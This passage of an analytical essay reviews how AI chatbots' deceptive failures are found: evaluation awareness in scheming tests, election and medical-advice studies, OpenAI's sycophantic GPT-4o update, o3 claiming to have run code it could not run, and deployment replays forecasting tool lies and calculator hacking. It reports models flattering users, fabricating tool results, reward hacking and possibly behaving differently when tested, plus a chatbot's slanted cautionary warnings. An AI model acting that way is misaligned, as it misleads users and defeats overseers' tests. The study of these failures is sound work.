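| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking (cheating) tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
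| OpenAI-Proof QA (research questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The 98.9% to 100% in the first column measures how easy the tests are to recognise and doesn't show how often the model taking them noticed. The detector read a finished transcript and only had to judge whether it was a test, while the model had a task to do and wasn't asked whether it was real. Williams and colleagues found from the detector's reasoning that it mostly relied on obvious features of format, like exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

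The mathematics row shows why recognition alone proves little. Competition problems are easy to recognize, and the detector identified them 99.93% of the time. Yet the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test and rarely considered how someone might be scoring it. Even if the model had noticed it was being tested, it would still have had to solve the problem.

Scheming tests are a more serious worry, because a model that can identify their purpose could pass by behaving well until they end. In about a quarter of those runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. It may also have recognized the test in some of the other runs without writing that it had.

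A model that suspects it is being tested could score better or worse than it should. It might tell the father the truth about the mammoths but lie to a real customer, so the benchmark would underestimate the danger. Or it might treat the father as fictional and play along, so the benchmark would overestimate it. A high rate of evaluation awareness is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show which way to correct it.

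Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Mentions of testing or oversight in a model's reasoning were more often judged to have influenced its decisions in alignment tests than in a deployment simulation. But this judgement depends on an interpretation of the reasoning trace, and a fact can appear there without affecting what the model does. The alignment tests also involve different tasks from the simulated conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

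A direct test would keep the task the same and change only the signs that it's a test. The tester could give the letting agent's chatbot the same boiler question in two versions, one from a John Doe at ABC Company and one from a tenant with an ordinary name, an address and a few typing mistakes. If the model lied in 12 of 100 runs with the first version and 30 of 100 with the second, the signs of testing would have made the difference. This is another controlled experiment with no user present. An observer of real use would see only the tenant's version and have nothing to compare it with.

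The figures so far suggest that the usual alignment tests look so unlike ordinary use that a good result is weak evidence of good behaviour with users. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because it at least shows that the model can produce the lie. The deployment simulations were almost exactly as hard to recognise as real conversations, which suggests that the problem comes mostly from how people write tests, not from the absence of a live user.

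### The voting test and the developer interface

A study of AI answers about the US midterm elections of November 2026 used much more natural questions, which the researchers took word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. It covered 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and two AI features of Google's search engine. Gardner (2026) reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* for Innovating for the Public Good, the non-profit she founded, which had commissioned the study.

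In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate statement. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

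Anthropic disputed what the test had measured. The company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used the company's developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft instead said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

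The objection is fair in principle, since a developer interface leaves out much of the consumer product. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) says the company's election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information. If the app did that and the developer interface didn't, the test would have counted wrong answers that a voter using the app would have seen next to a link to accurate information.

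The same issue came up in a test before the previous presidential election. In *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), the test's organisers reported that election officials and other experts had rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. They too had used developer interfaces. They acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but argued that chatbots and other services run on the same underlying systems. That makes the result relevant to the chatbots, but it doesn't show how much the chatbots' own accuracy would differ.

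The non-profit's reply in 2026 is better evidence because it compares the two routes, which is what the dispute requires. A thorough comparison would put the same questions to both several times on the same day, since a chatbot's answers can vary between attempts. If the error rates matched, the missing safeguards would make no practical difference. If the app did much better, the one-in-three figure would apply to the interface programmers use but not to the chatbot voters use.

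Neither result would give the number of people misled. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. That share includes questions about candidates and polls as well as deadlines, so multiplying it by one in three would not give that number. Some voters will also have checked the date elsewhere.

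An error rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the results should be compared with existing ways of searching, which were never perfectly neutral either. A chatbot that gets one voting question in ten wrong is a bad source for a voter who would otherwise have checked a county website that is always right, but it may be an improvement for one who would have relied on a relative's Facebook post.

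As the voting dispute shows, a test of a model on its own can leave out the user, the product around the model, or both. MASK and the 2024 voting test left out both. A tester can leave out only the user by typing the autocomplete questions into the ordinary Claude app, with its search tools and safeguards switched on, and marking the answers against each state's official rules. Anthropic couldn't have objected that the safeguards were off in that test.

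## Three failures found by putting people and models together

The voting study included no voters, so it couldn't show whether a wrong deadline misled anyone. The medical trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave the same problems to models alone and to people using those models, so it could measure the difference a user makes.

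### A medical trial with invented patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

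The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant did one or two scenarios, until there were 600 responses per group. In each one, they had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

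When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases. The chatbot users were clearly worse than the control group at naming conditions and about as good at deciding what to do. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so existing differences between them are an unlikely explanation.

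### Where the right answers went

We can trace a correct diagnosis through this system much as Hutchins traced a bearing. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69%, averaged over the three models. Participants then wrote one down in at most 34% or 35%. The correct diagnosis was therefore lost before the model replied in roughly 26% of cases, and between the reply and the participant's final answer in roughly another 34%.

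That split is approximate. In the solo test, the researchers asked the models for a list of conditions, which a participant might never do. Some participants probably also named a condition the model hadn't mentioned, which would make the second loss larger than it looks.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

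Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the 34% or so they would have gotten by picking suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

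The models also made mistakes. Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the replies. GPT-4o suggested to one that it might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and painkillers. It told the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean commented that "very, very small words make very big differences". Some difference in the advice would be reasonable, since sudden onset is a warning sign, but the first reply was still bad advice because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is alarming even without it.

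That reply was a deceptive failure in the broad sense, because a person with a brain haemorrhage could have read it and concluded that they had a migraine. Most of the lost answers in the trial were failures of communication instead. A model hasn't misled anyone if it is given only half the symptoms and replies reasonably to those, or if it names gallstones in a list that the user then ignores.

It also found that GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical questions, although they had done worse at naming conditions. The other two chatbot groups didn't differ from the control group in this respect. The GPT-4o result matters for detecting deception because just asking those users how it went would have given a favourable impression.

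### Why simulated patients did better than people

The researchers checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several pairings of model and scenario, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. Higher exam scores were not associated with better results for users.

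For a second comparison, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o and instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language and invent no symptoms. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. They also behaved far more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

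A simulation that gives scores that are too high could still be useful if people also did worse in the scenarios where simulated patients did worse. This simulation barely met that condition. When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, people using the same model scored only about two or three points higher, and the margins of error were nearly as large as those differences or larger. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to people's scores.

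The most likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and repeats it fairly completely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Neither study was medical, but many of the real participants in the trial did hold back information.

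This is a problem for tools like Petri, which rely on a model to play the user. Petri can still show that a chatbot is capable of a particular lie, but it is much less likely to find failures that start when a real person forgets to mention something.

Bean and colleagues seem close to the argument for replacement when they call for moving from benchmarks and simulations to safety testing with real users, but their own diagnosis depended on a test without users. If they had known only that chatbot users named a relevant condition about a third of the time, the obvious explanation would have been that the models didn't know enough medicine. The models' 94.9% in the test without users rules that out. The user testing they recommend is also different from ethnography. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares it to clinical trials of new medicines in a statement from the Oxford Internet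 Institute.

An ethnographer would have struggled to find this result. An observer sitting with someone who had a real headache wouldn't know the cause, so couldn't tell whether the right diagnosis had been lost. The observer also couldn't say whether the same person would have done better with a search engine. But the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 each to think about somebody else's symptoms, and a frightened person might describe their own more fully, or much less clearly.

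### Later trials and real patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are now old. Later trials have used newer systems, and some have included people with real symptoms, but these trials measured different things.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, those four versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Whether the chatbot followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own made no significant difference.

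So a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out if it asks. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five likely conditions, not what the user concluded from it. The larger loss in the earlier trial came after the model had replied, and this study doesn't show whether interviewing users reduces that loss. Also, the version that let users lead was plain Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a recent model.

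*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a similar gap. Researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two structured versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured versions more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Given the GPT-4o users' recommendations, these self-reports are fairly weak evidence that people understood their situation better. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, which is stronger evidence.

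*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, comes closest to repeating the original design. According to its registry entry, the trial compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet searches among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Its results would be the most direct evidence on whether a newer model closes the gap.

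Doctors seem to get more out of these models than the public did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. More worryingly, they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when none of its cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when one did. Supporting citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%, so ignoring citations wouldn't be a good policy.

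This is closer to deception than anything in Bean and colleagues' main results, because the citation makes a false answer more convincing to an expert. But the effect may be smaller than those percentages suggest, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may be quicker to see support for it.

In the most natural of these studies, *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly selected patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits, and the researchers compared the conversation logs with the hospital's records. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it recommended diagnostic tests, it gave no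 such warning 94.5% of the time.

Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to get a test, from 23%. Only 17% of them used it. If the offer made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, the effect on users was about six times as large, or roughly 27 points for prescriptions and 16 for tests.

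Every one of those warnings could be true, but a patient who took the advice as neutral would still have a false impression of it, and one conversation wouldn't reveal the slant. Chen and colleagues blame developers' fear of legal liability. This is plausible, since OpenAI's published guidelines mention protecting the company from legal harm, but the experiment varied access to the chatbot, not the reasons for its caution. It also doesn't show whether the patients ended up better off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been appropriate treatment and the extra tests may have cost more than they were worth. Still, by combining random assignment with logs, records and surveys, Chen and colleagues found a subtle effect of ordinary use on real patients without observing consultations in person.

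### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was markedly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

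The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

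Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. That fits the second premise, that a system can have properties nobody can find by examining its parts. But the parts here were all changes to one model, and anyone could have tested the finished model for flattery without involving a user.

OpenAI did run several checks before the release:

| Check | What it measured | Outcome | What it left out |
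|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Any specific test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release | Flattery of ordinary users |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version | Whether the replies they liked were accurate or good for them |
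| Spot checks by expert staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off | A clear name for the problem, or any measure of its size |

In an A/B test, a company gives a small share of its users the new version and compares their reactions with everybody else's. This was the only one of the four checks that used real people using the chatbot for their own purposes, and it was probably the most misleading. The man whose short story ChatGPT called brilliant would have clicked the thumbs-up button straight away. The literary agents' rejections would have arrived weeks later, and the test would have missed them. If flattery raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 84%, the company would have no way to tell that increase from one caused by better answers.

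Natural use doesn't always reveal what benchmarks miss. Here it gave the wrong answer because the company measured users' approval. A study comparing the same users' beliefs about their stories or business plans with the facts might well have given the right answer.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but nobody named it during this round of testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' vague feeling against favourable test results and apparently happy users. It released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

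That is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how much weight such a feeling deserves. If testers are uneasy about ten updates and only one is bad, blocking all ten would hold back nine good ones, though that might still be worth it for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A less disruptive response would have been to find out what was bothering the testers. Checking whether the new version praised a user's own work more than a stranger's would probably have taken an afternoon.

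On the navigation bridge, too, the person who caught an error sometimes only complained, and the others had to work out what was wrong, though the sailors at least had another position fix three minutes later.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback from users. It doesn't say which of these was decisive. Large-scale use clearly helped to expose the problem, but the company doesn't describe researchers studying particular users over time. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to give spot checks more weight. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, in order to test for a failure that people had already noticed.

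### Invented code runs in o3

The third failure is the closest to the loan example. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that the model repeatedly said it had run code, although it had no tool for running code in these tests.

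In one conversation, a person asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and said it had tested it with a program. When the person pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying mistake and still claimed to have used the program.

Testers at Transluce noticed this behaviour while talking to o3. To see how extensive it was, they used another language model as an investigator. It played the user, asked for things that would normally require code, and then asked how o3 had got its answer. The human prompters and AI agents together produced more than 1,000 conversations, which the researchers searched for patterns using software. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

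As with the loan, checking the answer against a key would have exposed the wrong number but not the false explanation. The testers could catch both because they knew that no code tool was connected, so any claim to have run a program was false. They didn't need to search a log for a missing call. The person asking about a loan can't rule out such a claim this way, because the real ChatGPT often can run code.

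The 71 transcripts, about 7% of 1,000, can't be turned into a failure rate because both the people and the AI agents were trying to provoke false claims, and most ChatGPT users never ask a model how it tested a prime number. Transluce found similar claims from two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, so the problem wasn't limited to one unfinished version of o3. The wider problem persists in models newer than o3. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests with faulty tools, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented some of their answers.

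Finding this failure didn't require field observation. The human prompters didn't need a large prime number, and an AI agent could trigger the same failure without them. The people contributed the suspicion that led them to ask a second question. Once somebody has thought of that question, researchers can use a benchmark to repeat it a thousand times.

### What fieldwork could have added

Nobody found any of these failures through ethnography in Hutchins's sense, which would have meant spending weeks with people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes and tracing how information moved between them. This is strong evidence that observing natural use wasn't necessary to find these failures. It is much weaker evidence about whether fieldwork would have found them too, because there's no sign that anyone was trying it.

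The cases support testing with people. People found the failures by reading the transcripts, feeling uneasy about a reply or asking where a number had come from, and no scoring rule required this. Ethnographers are trained to notice such things. But these investigators also had, or could have had, a quick way to check their suspicions. Bean and colleagues had the doctors' lists, OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o to compare with the new one, and Transluce knew that no code tool was connected. An ethnographer observing someone at home would usually have none of these.

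The medical trial left open why so many people read a correct suggestion and then didn't write it down. Fieldwork would probably have been most useful for answering this question. The transcripts contain only what participants typed. A researcher sitting next to them might have seen that they stopped reading after the first condition on the list, or heard them dismiss gallstones because an uncle had had them and it looked nothing like this. Another trial could easily test the first explanation by changing the order of the list.

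## Finding failures in records and replays of real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot already has transcripts of people using it for their own purposes. If someone can find deceptive failures in those transcripts, or by replaying them, the fourth premise is wrong as stated. Natural use would still matter, but nobody would have to observe it in person.

The most thorough attempt so far is the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues ran at OpenAI. A detector meant to identify tests could barely distinguish the simulation from real use.

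### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a traveller exchanges a few messages with GPT-5.2 about a trip to an island, then asks when the last ferry leaves. To simulate the launch of GPT-5.4, the researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer to that question and everything after it. They give the shortened conversation to GPT-5.4, which writes its own answer. The traveller never sees this answer.

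The researchers choose these stopping points at random from recent traffic, so the replay should have about the same mix of questions about ferries, homework and divorce as real use. They also don't have to guess which questions will cause failures.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. For each kind on the list, the researchers write a grader, a set of instructions that a language model follows to label replies, and then freeze it. The share of replayed replies that a grader labels as failures is the forecast rate for that failure. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

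Benchmarks rarely include a check like the last one. A MASK score isn't a prediction about ordinary use, so users' later experience can't show that it was wrong.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write a reasoning trace before they reply. The graders ran on GPT-5 Thinking and labelled only the last reply in each conversation, using 20 categories that ranged from harassment to false claims about tools.

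### How often GPT-5.4 misled people

Seven of the categories describe a chatbot misrepresenting the facts, its work or itself. The rates below are per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Failure | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents as true something that its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
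| Misrepresented work | Claims to have done the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
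| Claimed experience | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | Says it is working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The false claim about Python in the loan example would probably count as lying about tools. GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 480. At that rate, a popular product would produce around 207,000 such lies in a hundred million replies.

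The rates can't be added up, because one reply may belong to several categories. As the graders count it, between about 0.3% and 1.1% of replies contain at least one of these seven failures. The share would be lowest if the categories overlapped as much as possible and highest if they never overlapped.

That still isn't the share of replies that are false, because the category of fabricated facts includes a false statement only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true. If GPT-5.4 had miscalculated the loan payment and its reasoning had shown no sign of the error, the wrong figure wouldn't count. Williams and colleagues also say that they have validated the graders but that the graders may still make mistakes.

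The rate of lying about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. A company that saw a forecast of 198, when the previous model's rate was 65, could delay the release or find out what had changed. Natural conversations triggered this deceptive failure, and the researchers found it without observing users in person.

The team didn't have that number before the release, though. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the forecasts were blind to the results, but some of them weren't available when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model.

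### 92% against 54%

The study's main result is that replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%) of the 13 large changes in disallowed content that OpenAI had also tried to predict with its "challenging prompts". The prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 (54%).

A change counted as large if the rate of a category, such as hate or sexual content, differed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. None of the 13 involves deception, because OpenAI has challenging prompts only for disallowed content. Williams and colleagues also report 84% for large changes across all the categories they tracked, including the deceptive ones, but they give no score for challenging prompts to compare it with.

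Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe. Those comparisons were ties, which counted as misses. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the prompts seven times. The ties show a real weakness in the prompts, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But ten cases are too few to show that replays are much better in general.

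A harder competitor is the assumption that nothing will change, so that each GPT-5.4 rate will equal the GPT-5.2 rate. This costs nothing and requires no replay. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies and *K* is the number the grader labelled as failures. A lower score is better. A forecaster who says a failure will almost never happen scores very badly if it happens often.

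The replays scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The good forecast for lying about tools improved the total by 0.00097. The forecast for fabricated facts, which predicted that the rate would halve when it actually rose, made the total worse by 0.00100, and the forecast for calculator hacking made it worse by another 0.00057. The assumption of no change did better in five of the seven categories in the table.

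An error in an early version of the analysis made the replays look better. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 when it was 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look badly wrong in that category. They found the mistake and reported that correcting it hurt their method. They also corrected an error in the estimates from challenging prompts, and that correction made the competing method stronger.

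Williams and colleagues point out that replays did better than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Companies need forecasts to anticipate such changes, but before a release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

A company has to start from the changes the replay predicts. In the table, the replay predicted four changes at least that large: a rise in lying about tools, and falls in fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claimed experience. Two of the four behaviours changed in the predicted direction. The other two were predicted to fall but rose, so a manager who saw only the forecasts would have mistaken two deteriorations for improvements. With so few cases, the true success rate could be much higher or lower.

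Across all the models and categories, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too, because a failure that is common in one model tends to be common in the next.

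Even failure rates in real conversations varied while a single model was in use, often more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions could explain part of this. Someone who spent one week in an office with GPT-5.1 and another with GPT-5.2, and found more invented facts in the second week, could easily blame the change of model by mistake.

### Calculator hacking

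Suppose a user asks what 17.5% of £2,340 is. In calculator hacking, the chatbot types the calculation into its web browsing tool, gets £409.50, and acts as though it had searched for the answer. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

The answer is right, and the harm in any one case is small. But the user may think a web page supports the figure when the chatbot only calculated it. The reply would pass a check against an answer key. Someone watching the screen might see a note that a search took place, followed by a correct number, and have no reason to be suspicious. The tool log is the obvious place to look, because it would show arithmetic instead of a search query.

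Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later replayed that model's launch, and their automated audit of the replies detected the behaviour. They conclude that the audit "would have surfaced it before release". (OpenAI's summary also says at one point that the method "was able to surface" it before release, which suggests a stronger result than the paper reports.) This was the only new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, so the audit has been tested on only one known case, in hindsight. The case was also easy, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

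For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The problem had tripled, but anyone relying on the forecast would have thought it had nearly disappeared.

To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of questions were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rate had to come from the replay itself. Most of the biggest errors did. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

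This is reassuring if the fix works, because changes in how people use a new model would be a much harder problem. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but that result alone can't show whether both errors were small or they offset each other.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers assumed that the audit would always notice a new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 turns. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 turns would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is around half a percent. So if the assumption holds, the audit would very probably have found any new behaviour more common than that.

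This is a big assumption. A new kind of deception may be hard to notice for the same reasons it deceives people, and finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight doesn't show that the audit would catch a subtle one every time. OpenAI says the method can't find failures rarer than about one message in 200,000, and describes the replays as a complement to adversarial testing.

### Why tools are hard to replay

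The student who asked about internships in Boston got a wrong answer because a listings service returned an empty list. If a company replays the same conversation six months later, the tool may return different results because the service has new listings or someone has fixed the fault.

Some tools also let a chatbot edit files, send messages or delete records. If a replay let an unreleased model use these tools on live systems, the model could cause the damage that the replay was meant to predict.

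Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a session. The simulator could see the original session and copy the real result if the new model made the same call. It also had the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

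In a test of realism, a third model saw the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, the third model wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulation had all the help, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions to GPT-5.4 also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

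That is good evidence for coding sessions, but the researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a fake ending that a model can't distinguish from a real one may still affect behaviour differently. In the internship example, if the new model also searches for "internship", the simulator can copy the empty list from the record. If it searches for "summer placement", the simulator has to work out how the real service would have handled a term it may not recognise. The simulator might supply three plausible placements, and the failure would not appear in the replay.

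Faults like this can lead models to deceive. Kaynar and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues both got models to fabricate answers by making tools fail silently, and Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. A replay in which every tool works would probably underestimate how often models lie in this way.

### Replaying conversations that anyone can read

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations, so an outside auditor needs another source. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to the publication of their anonymised transcripts.

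Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. There was little reason to expect much, because the conversations were two or three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

WildChat gave better results than that suggests. In the version that Williams and colleagues report, which covers three of the models, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although that behaviour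 didn't exist when people wrote the messages.

The results are least accurate for the deceptive categories. Sheahan and Carroll mark six categories as closely connected to agentic use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools over many steps. These are the first five in the table above plus claimed background work, so they include nearly every deceptive failure in the study. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

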